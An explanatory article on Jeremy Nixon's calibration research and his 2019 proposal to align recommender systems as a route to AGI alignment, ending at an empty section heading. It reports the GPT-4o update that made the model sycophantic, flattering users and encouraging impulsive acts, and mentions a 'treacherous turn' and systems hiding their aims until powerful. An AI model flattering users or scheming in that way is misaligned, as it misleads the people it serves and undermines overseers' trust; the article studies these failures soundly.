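# Jeremy Nixon on Recommender Systems, AI Alignment and AI Risk

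## Nixon's early career and his research on calibration

Jeremy Nixon is a machine learning researcher and entrepreneur. He worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, and later co-founded AGI House, a shared house and events venue for AI developers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Readers in the effective altruism movement know him chiefly for *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a forum post he wrote with Vendrov in May 2019. Vendrov and Nixon argued that fixing commercial software that already shaped what people read and watched would also help with the later problem of machines that outdo people. Most discussion of AI's future at the time was about that later problem.

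A recommender system narrows a large stock of items, such as posts, videos or products, to the few each user sees. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want or value. Much of the worry about alignment concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks, though Nixon applies the term to something weaker. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find where effort does the most good, and a cause area is a problem its members might devote money or careers to.

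Nixon grew up in Michigan and studied applied mathematics at Harvard, in the class of 2015. He told the physicist Steve Hsu in Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers*, a podcast interview from early 2026, that he was reading LessWrong by 2011. Much of the early argument about dangerous AI took place on LessWrong, a forum on rationality. He never did a doctorate, and describes his years at Google Brain as a well-paid substitute for one. By May 2021 he had left and founded Consilience, an information retrieval company, according to his biography in Clearer Thinking's *Knowledge Management and Deugenesis* (2021). He and four others co-wrote a follow-up on recommender systems, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021).

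### Calibration and how to measure it

The part of his research at Google Brain that bears most directly on AI safety concerns calibration: the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. An image classifier gives every possible class a probability. It is calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives some class a probability of 90%, that class is the true one 90% of the time. Formally, for every class $y$ and every probability $p$,

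$$P(Y = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p,$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $y$.

Wang (2023), in the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning*, credits Chuan Guo and colleagues with showing in 2017 that modern neural networks predict accurately but are poorly calibrated, and mostly too confident. One remedy is recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities without retraining it. The simplest version, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Nixon, Dusenberry and five colleagues argued in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that the usual measure of calibration was not a reliable way to tell whether such a fix had worked.

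That yardstick is expected calibration error (ECE). It takes the model's top prediction for each case, sorts these predictions into bins of equal width by their probability (0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on), and compares two averages in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $B$ is the number of bins, $n_b$ the number of predictions in bin $b$, and $N$ the total number of predictions. The accuracy, $\text{acc}(b)$, is the share of the bin's predictions that are correct, and the confidence, $\text{conf}(b)$, is their mean predicted probability. A score of zero appears to indicate perfect calibration.

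ECE uses only the probability a model gives its top prediction. That is enough when the choice is between rain and no rain, since one probability determines the other. With a hundred classes, it leaves ninety-nine probabilities unchecked, and a doctor may care a good deal about the second or third most likely disease. Nixon and his co-authors trained simple classifiers on images of handwritten digits, with some of the labels assigned at random. As they increased the share of random labels, the models became less confident, and ECE left out more predictions that mattered.

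The fixed bins cause other problems. Neural networks tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so one or two of the usual ten to twenty bins hold most of the data and largely determine the score. Narrower bins show finer detail, but each holds fewer predictions, so its averages are noisier. Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can also cancel out.

The paper's appendix has a short code example of such cancelling. A model chooses between two classes 1,000 times. In 450 cases it picks the first class with confidence 0.52 and is wrong every time. In the other 550 it picks the first class with confidence 0.58 and is right every time. With ten bins, all 1,000 predictions fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. Accuracy in that bin is 550/1,000 = 0.55, and mean confidence is (450 × 0.52 + 550 × 0.58)/1,000 = 0.553. ECE is the difference, 0.003, which looks close to perfect. But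 confidence is off by 0.52 in the first group and 0.42 in the second, a weighted average of 0.465.

To deal with these faults the paper introduces adaptive calibration error (ACE):

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|\text{acc}(r,k) - \text{conf}(r,k)\bigr|$$

ACE covers all $K$ classes, not just the top one. For each class, it sorts the predicted probabilities and divides them into $R$ bins with equal numbers of predictions, so the bins are narrower where there are more predictions. For the 1,000 predictions, with two bins of 500 for each class, the calculation is as follows.

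| Class | Probabilities in the bin | Share truly in the class | Mean probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 450 at 0.52, 50 at 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.526 | 0.426 |
| First | 500 at 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.580 | 0.420 |
| Second | 500 at 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| Second | 50 at 0.42, 450 at 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.474 | 0.426 |

The average gap is about 0.42, so ACE detects the miscalibration that ECE missed. The example somewhat favors ACE, however, because both scores depend on where the bin edges fall. With one bin per class, ACE would also be 0.003, while ECE with twenty bins instead of ten would separate the two groups and give the full 0.465. The paper also acknowledges that where predictions are sparse, an adaptive bin has to cover a wide range to fill up, so it groups dissimilar probabilities together.

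### How far the choice of metric matters

ECE and ACE differ in more than one respect, so Nixon and his coauthors separated the differences by defining a general calibration error with five two-way choices: even or adaptive bins, top prediction or all predictions, classes scored separately or pooled, very small probabilities kept or dropped, and the L1 or L2 norm. The L1 norm adds up the gaps between accuracy and confidence. The L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, so large gaps count for more. Together, the five choices give 32 metrics.

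They then took one network's predictions on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, recalibrated them by eight methods, and ranked the methods by each of the 32 metrics. The rankings varied with the metric, and six of the eight methods came first under at least one. Under ECE, temperature scaling came first and class-conditional histogram binning came sixth. The latter replaces each probability with the success rate of similar predictions on held-out data, class by class. Changing ECE only to score the classes separately moved this method to first, and then switching from L1 to L2 as well moved it to last. The published table gives ranks rather than scores, so some of these reversals may rest on tiny differences, and they all come from a single network. Even so, a researcher who reports one metric could have reached a different conclusion with a similar one.

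A second result is that ECE can overstate the improvement from methods that resemble it. Ordinary histogram binning, for example, averages within bins, as ECE does. On ImageNet, a far larger photograph collection, histogram binning cut ECE from 0.067 to 0.015. Scoring each class separately showed a smaller drop in error, from 0.224 to 0.181.

Choosing a replacement for ECE is harder, because nobody knows the true calibration error of a real network. Nixon and colleagues therefore judged metrics by their consistency. In one test, they varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 and checked whether a metric still ranked the recalibration methods in the same order. In another, they ranked ten networks of the same design using different metrics and measured how closely the rankings agreed. Both tests use a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The figures below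 are for CIFAR-10.

| Choice | Same order across bin counts | Same order across metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive bins / even bins | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.51 / 0.58 |
| All predictions / top only | 0.60 / 0.36 | 0.59 / 0.50 |
| Classes separate / pooled | 0.55 / 0.41 | 0.52 / 0.62 |
| L2 norm / L1 norm | 0.43 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.43 |

The paper recommends adaptive bins, separate classes and the L2 norm. The first test supports the advice on bins and classes, but the L1 norm did better than the L2 norm. The support for L2 comes from the second test, where it did better on CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images but worse on handwritten digits. In that test, even bins did better than adaptive ones on all three data sets. The evidence for ACE is therefore narrower than the paper's summary suggests. Adaptive bins make a ranking less sensitive to the number of bins, which is useful but does not show that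 the ranking is correct.

### ECE and ACE in later research

The criticism of ECE has lasted better than any particular replacement. Wang's survey credits the 2019 paper with identifying the bias that binning introduces and with adaptive ECE, a name often used for ACE. By 2026 such criticism was routine. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) calls ECE a biased estimate that depends strongly on the number of bins, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors within one bin can go undetected. But ECE is still the metric that scientific publications usually report, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject.

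Adaptive bins have found a modest practical use. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) compared several versions of ECE on synthetic data and found that the fixed-bin score changed by up to 0.02 as the number of bins rose from 5 to 50, while the adaptive score held steady. It recommends adaptive ECE for live monitoring, to avoid tuning the bins, but a different, bias-corrected version for reporting results. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) notes that bins with equal numbers of predictions also avoid the near-empty bins that even spacing produces, but that bin edges crowd together under either scheme when a classifier's outputs cluster near 0 and 1.

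The 2019 paper's experiments did not support its advice on the norm, but later theory gives that advice some support. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) reports that L1 versions of binned error have a statistical bias that cannot be removed without extra assumptions. The L2 version is also biased, but its bias in estimating the binned error fades as data accumulate, as long as the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases.

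Other researchers prefer to avoid bins. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, accept binned scores as a common way to evaluate models but not as a training target, because a model can reach zero error under one set of bins and still do badly under another. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, object even to the ideal form of ECE, which has no bins, because it is discontinuous. A slight change in a model's probabilities can make the score jump.

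Moving all 1,000 predictions to 0.55, a shift of at most 0.03, would make the model perfectly calibrated, because 55% of the cases belong to the first class. The exact error would fall from 0.465 to zero. The smooth calibration error that Futami and Nitanda study avoids such jumps. It measures how strongly the model's errors correlate with any gradually changing function of its predicted probability, and here it is about 0.017. By that standard the model was already close to calibrated, and the ECE of 0.003 is less misleading than the 2019 paper suggests. The model's real flaw is that it barely separates two groups of cases with opposite outcomes.

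### Why Nixon worked on uncertainty

In the interview with Manifold, Nixon says that one of his central motives for this research was a safety concern, "out of distribution control", meaning whether a machine learning system behaves unpredictably in conditions unlike its training data. He was worried about accidents. If a model's confidence drops when its errors become more likely, the people or software around it can slow down, ask for help or ignore its output before the mistake does harm. He saw this work as the closest that research at the frontier could bring him to the abstract question of whether a runaway superintelligence would be dangerous. It also left him doubting that AI would go as far, or as fast, as those who fear it expect.

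Calibration also matters in self-driving cars and medicine, where a confident mistake can injure someone. Nixon told the podcast NET Society that some of his uncertainty tools went into Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, and his website lists a 2019 paper, with Dusenberry as first author, on model uncertainty for electronic health records.

The calibration paper still does not fully address the concern that motivated it. Its definitions assume that all the data come from one fixed distribution, and its main experiments test networks on images similar to their training data. Its metrics are also averages, whereas accidents tend to be rare. According to the appendix, the difference between a risk of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 1,000 may matter far more than the difference between 0.3 and 0.301, but the metrics do not give it extra weight. A classifier could therefore do well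 on all 32 metrics and still be badly overconfident in the unfamiliar conditions that worried Nixon.

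## How work on recommender systems was meant to help align AGI

A well-calibrated model can still serve the wrong goal. A video site may predict very accurately whether someone will watch a clip to the end without having any information about whether they will be glad they did. Vendrov and Nixon began their 2019 post with this problem. Companies tune Facebook's news feed, YouTube's homepage, Netflix and Twitter to raise numbers that are easy to measure, such as clicks, time spent and daily active users. In their view, these numbers only weakly track what users care about, yet thousands of engineers and a significant share of the world's computing power go into raising them. People disputed from the start how much harm this does, and Vendrov later conceded that the post's evidence on that point was weak.

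Heavily optimizing a measure that is only weakly linked to quality tends to weaken that link further. Across all clips, people may watch the good ones longer on average. But a system that searches millions of clips for the longest watch time will also find some that hold attention for other reasons, such as outrage, and watch time alone cannot distinguish these from the good ones.

The post defines the alignment of recommenders in terms of users' values and describes three kinds of improvement. A better aligned system would serve a person's "extrapolated volition", meaning what the person would want with more information and more time to think. It would also need less effort from the user to reach a given level of alignment, and would carry less risk of severe harm, such as showing someone traumatizing or extremely manipulative material. This definition covers only the interests of the person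 receiving the recommendations. One commenter pointed out that research on fair ranking also considers the interests of whatever the system ranks, which matters when it ranks job applicants.

The paper sketched three designs. One recommender would estimate how a text affects the user emotionally and, if the user wanted, filter out texts that predictably make them angry. Another would let people state long-term goals in ordinary language, such as getting fit or seeing more of their friends, and would then slightly favor instructional videos or nearby social events. A third would send each user a monthly summary of how their time was divided between politics, sports, entertainment and education. A user who spent half their time on politics could ask to reduce it to a fifth, and the system would adjust its recommendations to match.

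All three depend on people saying what they want, and few people bother to. Facebook already let users rank particular friends higher, but the post admits that almost nobody did. When a commenter proposed a simple switch to turn off inflammatory political news, a reply guessed that 99% of users would never touch it. Besides being lazy, people might not trust a filter described so briefly, since it could also hide an important national story or a close friend's post.

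### Measuring what users want

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender read the post and did not understand the question of why such systems were not already aligned. The engineer wrote that people would certainly prefer Netflix's or YouTube's suggestions to random ones, so in a basic sense the systems are aligned. Without a way to measure alignment, nobody can tell whether a change improves it.

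Other readers suggested measures, the most modest of which was whether a user is better off because the recommender exists at all. The reader who suggested it had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than this reader wanted, and so doubted that everyone prefers them to random ones. Another reader proposed that Netflix survey people on whether it improves their lives and compare the answers with how much autoplay draws them in. Netflix could also experiment with giving less weight to ratings from late in a viewing session, and see whether people then search for more of what they watch.

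The engineer welcomed these ideas but saw obstacles. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows, and only a small fraction of them rate anything. If recommendations based on what people say they want lead more of them to cancel, it is unclear whether they truly preferred to have no subscription. Netflix makes its money from subscriptions rather than viewing hours, so in theory it departs from what people want only when what they pay for differs from what they want.

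That last argument is weaker for the free, advertising-funded feeds that the post mostly discusses, because their users don't decide each month whether the service is worth paying for. Even at Netflix, a subscriber's decision to keep paying reflects the whole catalogue, so it gives little guidance on which of two recommendations was better.

Extrapolated volition is hypothetical, so any measure of it has to be a substitute. Vendrov preferred deliberative retrospective judgment, meaning what people say about a recommendation after they have had time to reflect. Asking people about every item would be impractical.

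In the comments under Vendrov and Nixon's post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, sketched a cheaper procedure and three ways it could go wrong. A company would collect thousands of judgments, train a reward model to predict the judgment on new items, and optimize the recommender for the predicted score. With too few examples, the reward model might give high scores to terrible material unlike anything in its training data, such as posts encouraging people to kill themselves. If the people who supplied the judgments were unrepresentative, the system would steer users away from "mindless fun" even when they wanted it. People might also be bad at such judgments, remove every pleasure that seems unvirtuous, and then abandon the product. The first failure is the out-of-distribution problem that had motivated Nixon's work on uncertainty.

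Another commenter suggested that small representative panels of citizens could decide what a recommender should aim for. Shah thought such panels might help but saw no strong reason to expect that they would. A panel can choose a goal, but the company would still have to predict how well billions of individual recommendations meet it.

### Five problems shared with AGI alignment

Better feeds were worth having for their own sake, but the post's main argument concerns flow-through effects: work on recommender systems would also help align AGI. Recommenders already had billions of users, and researchers could try an idea on a deployed system, see how people responded and quickly discard it if it failed. They couldn't do this with AGI, which didn't exist yet. Early successes would also attract money and talent. Vendrov and Nixon listed five technical problems whose solutions seemed likely to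 help with both recommenders and AGI.

The first problem is robustness to adversaries, because an AGI must never fail catastrophically, even on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers had proposed several remedies, including mathematical verification, training on hostile inputs and red teaming, in which a developer's own testers attack the system. They had little basis for choosing between them. Meanwhile, intelligence agencies trying to influence elections and companies trying to climb the rankings were constantly attacking Facebook, Google Search and Twitter. These attackers had far greater resources than any internal red team. A commenter added that content creators adapt to every small change in a ranking algorithm.

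This is a realistic test, but mostly of failures that are tolerable if they are rare enough. A feed can let through some spam every day and still be useful. Learning to keep spam at a tolerable rate doesn't teach a team how to prevent a failure that must not happen even once.

The second problem is learning values from language. A thumbs up or down carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among sixteen videos at most four, while a sentence can explain what was wrong with all sixteen. The authors thought that the quantity of human feedback might limit how well most AI systems could be aligned, and that language was probably its cheapest and most plentiful form. More speculatively, they suggested language might also be an unusually accurate record of human values, since people learn values partly from stories, myths, holy books and moral claims.

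Careful judgments would still be scarce, and the third problem is how to make the most of them. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones. In active learning, the system helps choose which examples people label next, so that they do not spend time on easy cases. Safety researchers often tried such methods on small grid puzzles or simulated robots. Recommenders, by contrast, offered feedback of varying quality from millions of people, and goals such as "spend more time with my friends" that are much harder to specify than reaching a square on a grid.

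The fourth area is two-way communication between an AI system and its users. A safe system may have to explain its choices accurately. It may also have to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and, among other things, actively asks users to clarify what they want. The authors thought a recommender that people could talk to would be a good place to compare ways of doing both.

The last problem is the human side of supervision. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had argued that AI safety needed social scientists because several leading proposals depend on how well people judge. In debate, one of these proposals, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. Debate fails if people reliably fall for the worse argument. Vendrov and Nixon agreed that laboratory studies would help, but thought that deploying and studying better recommenders could be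 equally informative. Recommenders hold the largest records of real human decisions, and their designers constantly test ways to combine many people's ratings, reviews and votes into one judgment. Vendrov and Nixon wanted product designers and specialists in human-computer interaction to join the social scientists.

Some of the five problems are more closely tied to feeds than others. Feeds already had attackers and records of human choices in 2019. Values expressed in language and two-way communication would come only with new products, such as the conversational recommender among the authors' designs. For problems that depend on language or two-way communication, a feed had no obvious advantage over any other popular product in which people talk to a machine.

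### How the work could backfire

Vendrov and Nixon conceded that their proposal could increase the risk from AI in three ways. The most serious is false confidence. Recommenders were the most influential AI systems in most people's lives, and if they came to seem empathetic, transparent and reliable, the public might stop resisting the use of AI in criminal sentencing, finance or medicine. People would then hand over more and more decisions. If the methods behind these recommenders stopped working above some level of capability, people could gradually lose control, or face a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong.

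The second is dual use. A control that reduces anger can also be used to increase it, and a system that models someone's long-term goals can become more embedded in that person's life. A company could also use finer control over what people see to bury criticism of itself.

Partial alignment is the third, and it applies directly to the authors' first design. A filter against anger might suppress fully justified anger, and the post's examples are anger at genocide and at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. Political positions that tend to produce unpleasant emotions would also lose their audience. The authors were unsure whether that would be better or worse than feeds that promote outrage and fear.

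Commenters raised two more objections. One commenter thought the authors underrated the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. The post itself gives reasons for this worry. Better language understanding and more efficient learning from feedback make a system more useful to its owner as well as easier to direct, and the authors hoped early success would bring in money.

The other concern was which method would become standard. If recommender companies adopted a technique that could also work on far more advanced systems, many engineers outside the safety field would improve it. A quicker fix that did not scale could close off that opportunity. The comment named iterated amplification as a technique that could scale. A person works with several copies of an AI system to answer questions that neither could answer alone. Developers train a new system to imitate the combination, then repeat the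 process. Asked how this related to the post, Vendrov replied that the two were complementary and that amplification was very much worth trying on recommenders. But the post did not choose between methods, and Vendrov said they still had to be ranked, so the answer to the objection depended on choices not yet made.

### Working on AGI directly

Shah also objected to the flow-through argument itself. He argued that anyone mainly concerned with AGI alignment should do whatever helps it most, and he did not expect that to be work on recommenders. He thought a special talent for recommenders would seldom change this, because some AGI alignment research needs the same skills.

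His other reason was that he expected few lessons from recommenders to carry over. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, he wrote that the core of AI alignment is a system that acts deliberately and plans in situations its designers have not seen before, which recommenders do not do.

Vendrov called this the real crux and answered that a small but growing fraction of recommenders used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize reward over time. He argued that such systems could carry out complex and novel sequences of actions toward an objective, and that they constantly faced new situations because they worked in a changing world, unlike the toy environments common in alignment research. Shah asked how he knew. Most systems trained this way seemed to him to repeat whatever had worked before, with possible exceptions only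 among the very largest, such as the game-playing programs AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar.

Shah had the stronger argument. Reinforcement learning can reward a feed for actions whose benefits come later, such as gradually shifting a user toward material that keeps people watching. That is a reason to look for long-range strategies in feeds, but it does not show that any feed had one, and Vendrov offered no example. Still, the absence of planning weakens only part of the case for flow-through effects. Whether or not a system plans, aligning it requires learning what people value from what they say, generalizing from a small number of careful judgments, and finding out where human judges go wrong. Researchers would learn much less from feeds about a system that hides its aims until it is powerful.

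His more practical argument, that direct work is better, depends on what direct work is available. It was fair to argue in the 2019 post that recommenders gave researchers a deployed system with a vast number of users, which AGI research lacked, but that advantage did not last.

### Chat assistants and the same failure

Large-scale learning from human feedback reached the public mainly through chat assistants. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the language model's outputs. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Shah had sketched essentially the same procedure for feeds when he criticized Vendrov's proposal. InstructGPT's training used tens of thousands of prompts, far fewer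 than the clicks on a large feed.

The post was therefore right that language and human feedback would matter a great deal, but largely wrong about where the progress would come from. A modest number of careful judgments was enough to begin with, so the huge supply of mixed feedback on feeds was less of an advantage than the post had suggested. Assistants soon had the other advantages too: a mass public, users who tried hard to get around their rules, and two-way conversation. The post had listed personal assistant software as a less central kind of recommender, but it based its argument on feeds.

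The diagnosis carried over better. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once and that the update added a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its changes, taken together, had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so they probably made the shift worse.

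A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that the total reward for an answer is

$$R = (1 - w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}},$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' ratings. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on ratings ($w$) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
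| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The order reverses once $w$ passes one third. This can happen even though a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong and a click usually shows some interest. The problem comes from optimizing hard for a signal that also rewards something people would not endorse on reflection.

The episode supports the claim that feeds and assistants share a problem, but it is poor evidence that work on one had helped with the other. By 2025 the faults of feeds that optimize for clicks had been a public controversy for years, and OpenAI still released the update. Its checks included an A/B test, a method recommender teams also rely on, which gives two groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly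 off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the favorable A/B results when it decided to launch. It later committed to blocking launches over such problems even when A/B tests look good.

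## Whether it was a good cause: the 2019 estimates and the evidence since

Even if work on feeds could teach researchers something about AGI, altruists could work on other problems instead. Effective altruists usually compare causes by how much good one more person can do, so Vendrov and Nixon had to explain what outsiders could add to an industry with thousands of engineers. They also had to explain why Google and Facebook had not already built aligned recommenders if users would gain so much from them.

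Vendrov and Nixon reasoned that markets seldom leave a large profit unclaimed, so there had to be a structural cause. Aligned recommenders might not be worth much, or they might be very hard and expensive to build. Or the solution might be a public good, which everyone could use once someone had found it, so no single company had enough reason to pay for the search. They concluded that the cause was a mixture of difficulty and the public good problem. They cited as a precedent AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning popular for classifying images. Google neither invented nor funded AlexNet, but it invested immense resources after the breakthrough.

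In this model, aligned recommenders are inevitable. Companies and investors will invest heavily once the evidence that they are practical and profitable passes some threshold, and altruists can only bring that moment forward. In the authors' most optimistic case, a single paper or prototype taking one to three person-years brings it five years closer. In the most pessimistic, companies already spend enough and any extra effort is wasted. Their median guess was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years would bring it three years closer. They also put the chance that the model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined their analysis at about 30%.

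Some commenters thought the obstacle was incentives rather than a lack of research. One recalled that Netflix had once based its recommendations on users' ratings, which made good films much easier to find, but later moved to less aligned measures. If that is right, a company may abandon a better method, a possibility the AlexNet comparison leaves out. Another participant replied that most companies would adopt a robust, well-tested measure of user value even if it reduced short-term growth somewhat, and cited Twitter's call for research on the "health" of its conversations.

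### Working the numbers

The post measures the direct harm in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. It cites about 1 billion hours a day on Facebook, 1 billion on YouTube and 140 million on Netflix. These sum to 2.14 billion, but the post uses 2.4 billion, which is the same as 100 million people watching or scrolling around the clock, or 100 million user-years a year. It then assumes that aligned recommenders would raise wellbeing during that time by 1%:

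$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ QALYs a year.}$$

Using 2.14 billion hours gives about 890,000, but this change matters far less than the 1%, which is a guess. For someone who spends an hour a day on feeds, 1% comes to just over three and a half hours of healthy life a year. The authors thought 1% was conservative, but could easily see the total being a hundred times larger or smaller.

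To compare this with other causes, they used a scoring system from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organization. The organization's *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains that scale is the good a full solution would do, neglectedness reflects how few resources already go to the problem, and solvability is the share of the problem doubling those resources would solve. The scores are logarithmic, so two more points mean ten times as much, and adding the three scores gives a rough value for one more person's work.

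A loss of 1 million QALYs a year scores 8 for scale. Vendrov and Nixon thought probably fewer than 100 people worked full time on aligning recommenders, although thousands worked on recommenders in some way. They scored neglectedness at 6 to 8. They guessed that about 100 more people could solve a large part of the problem within a few years.

Estimating the effect on AI risk takes more steps. The post uses 80,000 Hours' estimates that AI risk has a scale of 3 billion QALYs a year and that doubling the $10 million then spent on it annually would cut the risk by about 1%. The post's guess is that solving recommender alignment would solve 1 to 10% of AGI alignment, which would cut AI risk by 0.01 to 0.1%.

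| | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct benefit, as scored in the post | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| Benefit through AI, as scored in the post | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |
| Benefit through AI, by 80,000 Hours' table | 15 | 6–8 | 0–2 | 21–25 |
| Work on AI risk itself | 15 | 8 | 4 | 27 |

The third row corrects an error in the post. In 80,000 Hours' table, solving 0.01% of a problem scores 0 and solving 0.1% scores 2, so the post gives the AI route one or two points too many. A later change to the table probably doesn't explain this, because the current version, applied to the figures for AI risk that the post quotes, still gives the 27 reported in 2019.

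The multiplication behind the 0.01 to 0.1% has a more serious problem. The 1% is the estimated effect of doubling spending on AI safety, not of solving alignment. If feeds contained 1 to 10% of the alignment problem, solving them should remove roughly 1 to 10% of the risk from misaligned AI. That would score 4 to 6 for solvability and raise the total to between 25 and 29, which could make work on feeds a better way to advance AGI alignment than working on it directly. This is hard to believe, and the weak point is probably the guess of 1 to 10%. The authors could imagine worlds where the figure was 0.1% or 90%.

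The scores also fit badly with the economic model. Ending the direct loss three years early would save 3 million QALYs, or 20,000 to 100,000 for each of the 30 to 150 person-years in the median guess. By 80,000 Hours' conversion, a total score of 20 to 23 means only about 100 to 3,000 QALYs a year for each extra person. The model assumes that a small team can change a whole industry, while the scores assume steady progress from a much larger workforce.

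Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. Taken at face value, they support Shah's advice that people who care most about AGI should work on it directly. The post's total for the AI route is one to four points below the score for AI risk, so an extra person would be roughly 3 to 100 times less useful on that route. With the corrected solvability score, that person would be 10 to 1,000 times less useful.

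### The dispute over harm

The post opened with the claim that recommenders had damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and caused political radicalization. Shah went through the four links given as evidence and disregarded two, which were news articles. The third seemed to be a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The fourth was about phones, whose effects could just as easily come from email as from recommenders. He was not convinced either way about whether recommenders were a major problem.

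If a change to people's feeds is as likely to make them slightly worse off as slightly better off, its expected benefit is zero, however many people it reaches. Shah thought this would be roughly true of any change made without a clear problem to fix. In that case, he also saw no reason to expect altruists to do better than the companies' own staff. Altruists have an advantage where a company's incentives differ from what is good for people, but someone first has to show where that happens.

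Vendrov conceded that he had come around to Shah's view of the evidence over the previous year, and that he should have marked his uncertainty more clearly and given the harms less prominence. A note dated October 18, 2021 now describes the evidence for concrete harms as "quite weak and speculative" and the main argument as not strongly dependent on it. Vendrov argued that some changes would be hugely positive even if recommenders were doing no particular damage. His examples were optimizing for people's considered judgments, letting people talk to the system in ordinary language, and opening its internals to researchers.

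Shah answered by describing how each could go wrong. People given a plain-language interface might use it to look for proof that the other political side is terrible and never search for evidence against their own, which would increase polarization faster than the old algorithm did. Researchers given access to a recommender's internals might find gender biases, and the company might respond to the bad publicity by scrapping the system, leaving its users with nothing. He offered these as illustrations, and they show only that it is uncertain whether a change would help or harm.

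Vendrov was right that the flow-through argument doesn't need proof of harm, since a feed could be a useful place to test alignment methods even if it were already fairly good. The direct estimate does need that proof, because it holds only if a 1% improvement is available and somebody can recognize it.

A commenter raised a different objection, replaceability, asking whether an altruist who took a job on recommenders would displace someone who wouldn't have seen the problem. The commenter thought people in the field probably knew the risks, since the subject had already had a great deal of attention, but would have changed their mind if a survey had found many of them unaware of the risks or too optimistic about them. This objection is stronger against joining a company's recommender team than against doing outside research that no company will pay for. Vendrov and Nixon themselves called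 low neglectedness the most serious objection from an effective altruist's point of view, because if aligned recommenders are coming anyway, other parts of AGI alignment need people more.

### What came of the proposal

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave the post third place and $250 in its monthly prize. CEA's *EA Forum Prize winners for May 2019* (2019) praises the post's coherent vision and its authors' frankness about their low confidence, but expresses uncertainty about whether feeds would ever become a major focus of research in effective altruism.

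The fullest continuation was *What are you optimizing for?*, the 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues. According to a footnote, Vendrov's and Nixon's employer had kept their names off earlier versions. The paper widens the aim from users' values to the goals of users, designers and society as a whole, and it describes what companies were already doing. The companies identify a problem, such as clickbait, and make it measurable, usually by having people label examples and training a classifier on the labels. They then adjust the recommender to show less of it.

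The method worked for a variety of problems, but one at a time and often after they had spread. A company that stops optimizing for clicks and starts optimizing for time in the app may reduce clickbait and increase addiction. It also tends to fix the problems that its own designers and their friends happen to notice. Stray and his co-authors proposed four directions instead:

- better measures of alignment, borrowing from existing surveys of wellbeing;
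- participation by users and others affected, as in a food delivery charity where drivers, donors and recipients each helped build a model of their preferences, and the models then voted on how to assign deliveries;
- systems that learn values through continuing interaction with users;
- reliance on informed judgments made after reflection, for example by asking people to review a month of their own use.

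These examples complicate the 2019 economic model, because companies were paying for partial fixes without waiting for a breakthrough. The paper also suggests that AI alignment research could provide methods for improving recommenders, whereas the case for the cause had relied mainly on recommender work helping alignment research.

Some money linked to effective altruism did reach this line of work. Stray later led a large experiment on feeds, described below, and one of its eight named funders was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes donations to groups concerned with the long-term survival of sentient life. That fund has also channeled $675,000 from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn to the movement's Long-Term Future Fund, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *July 2021*. But the experiment was about political polarization, so its funding is weak evidence that anyone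 had accepted the argument from AGI.

### Experiments on real feeds

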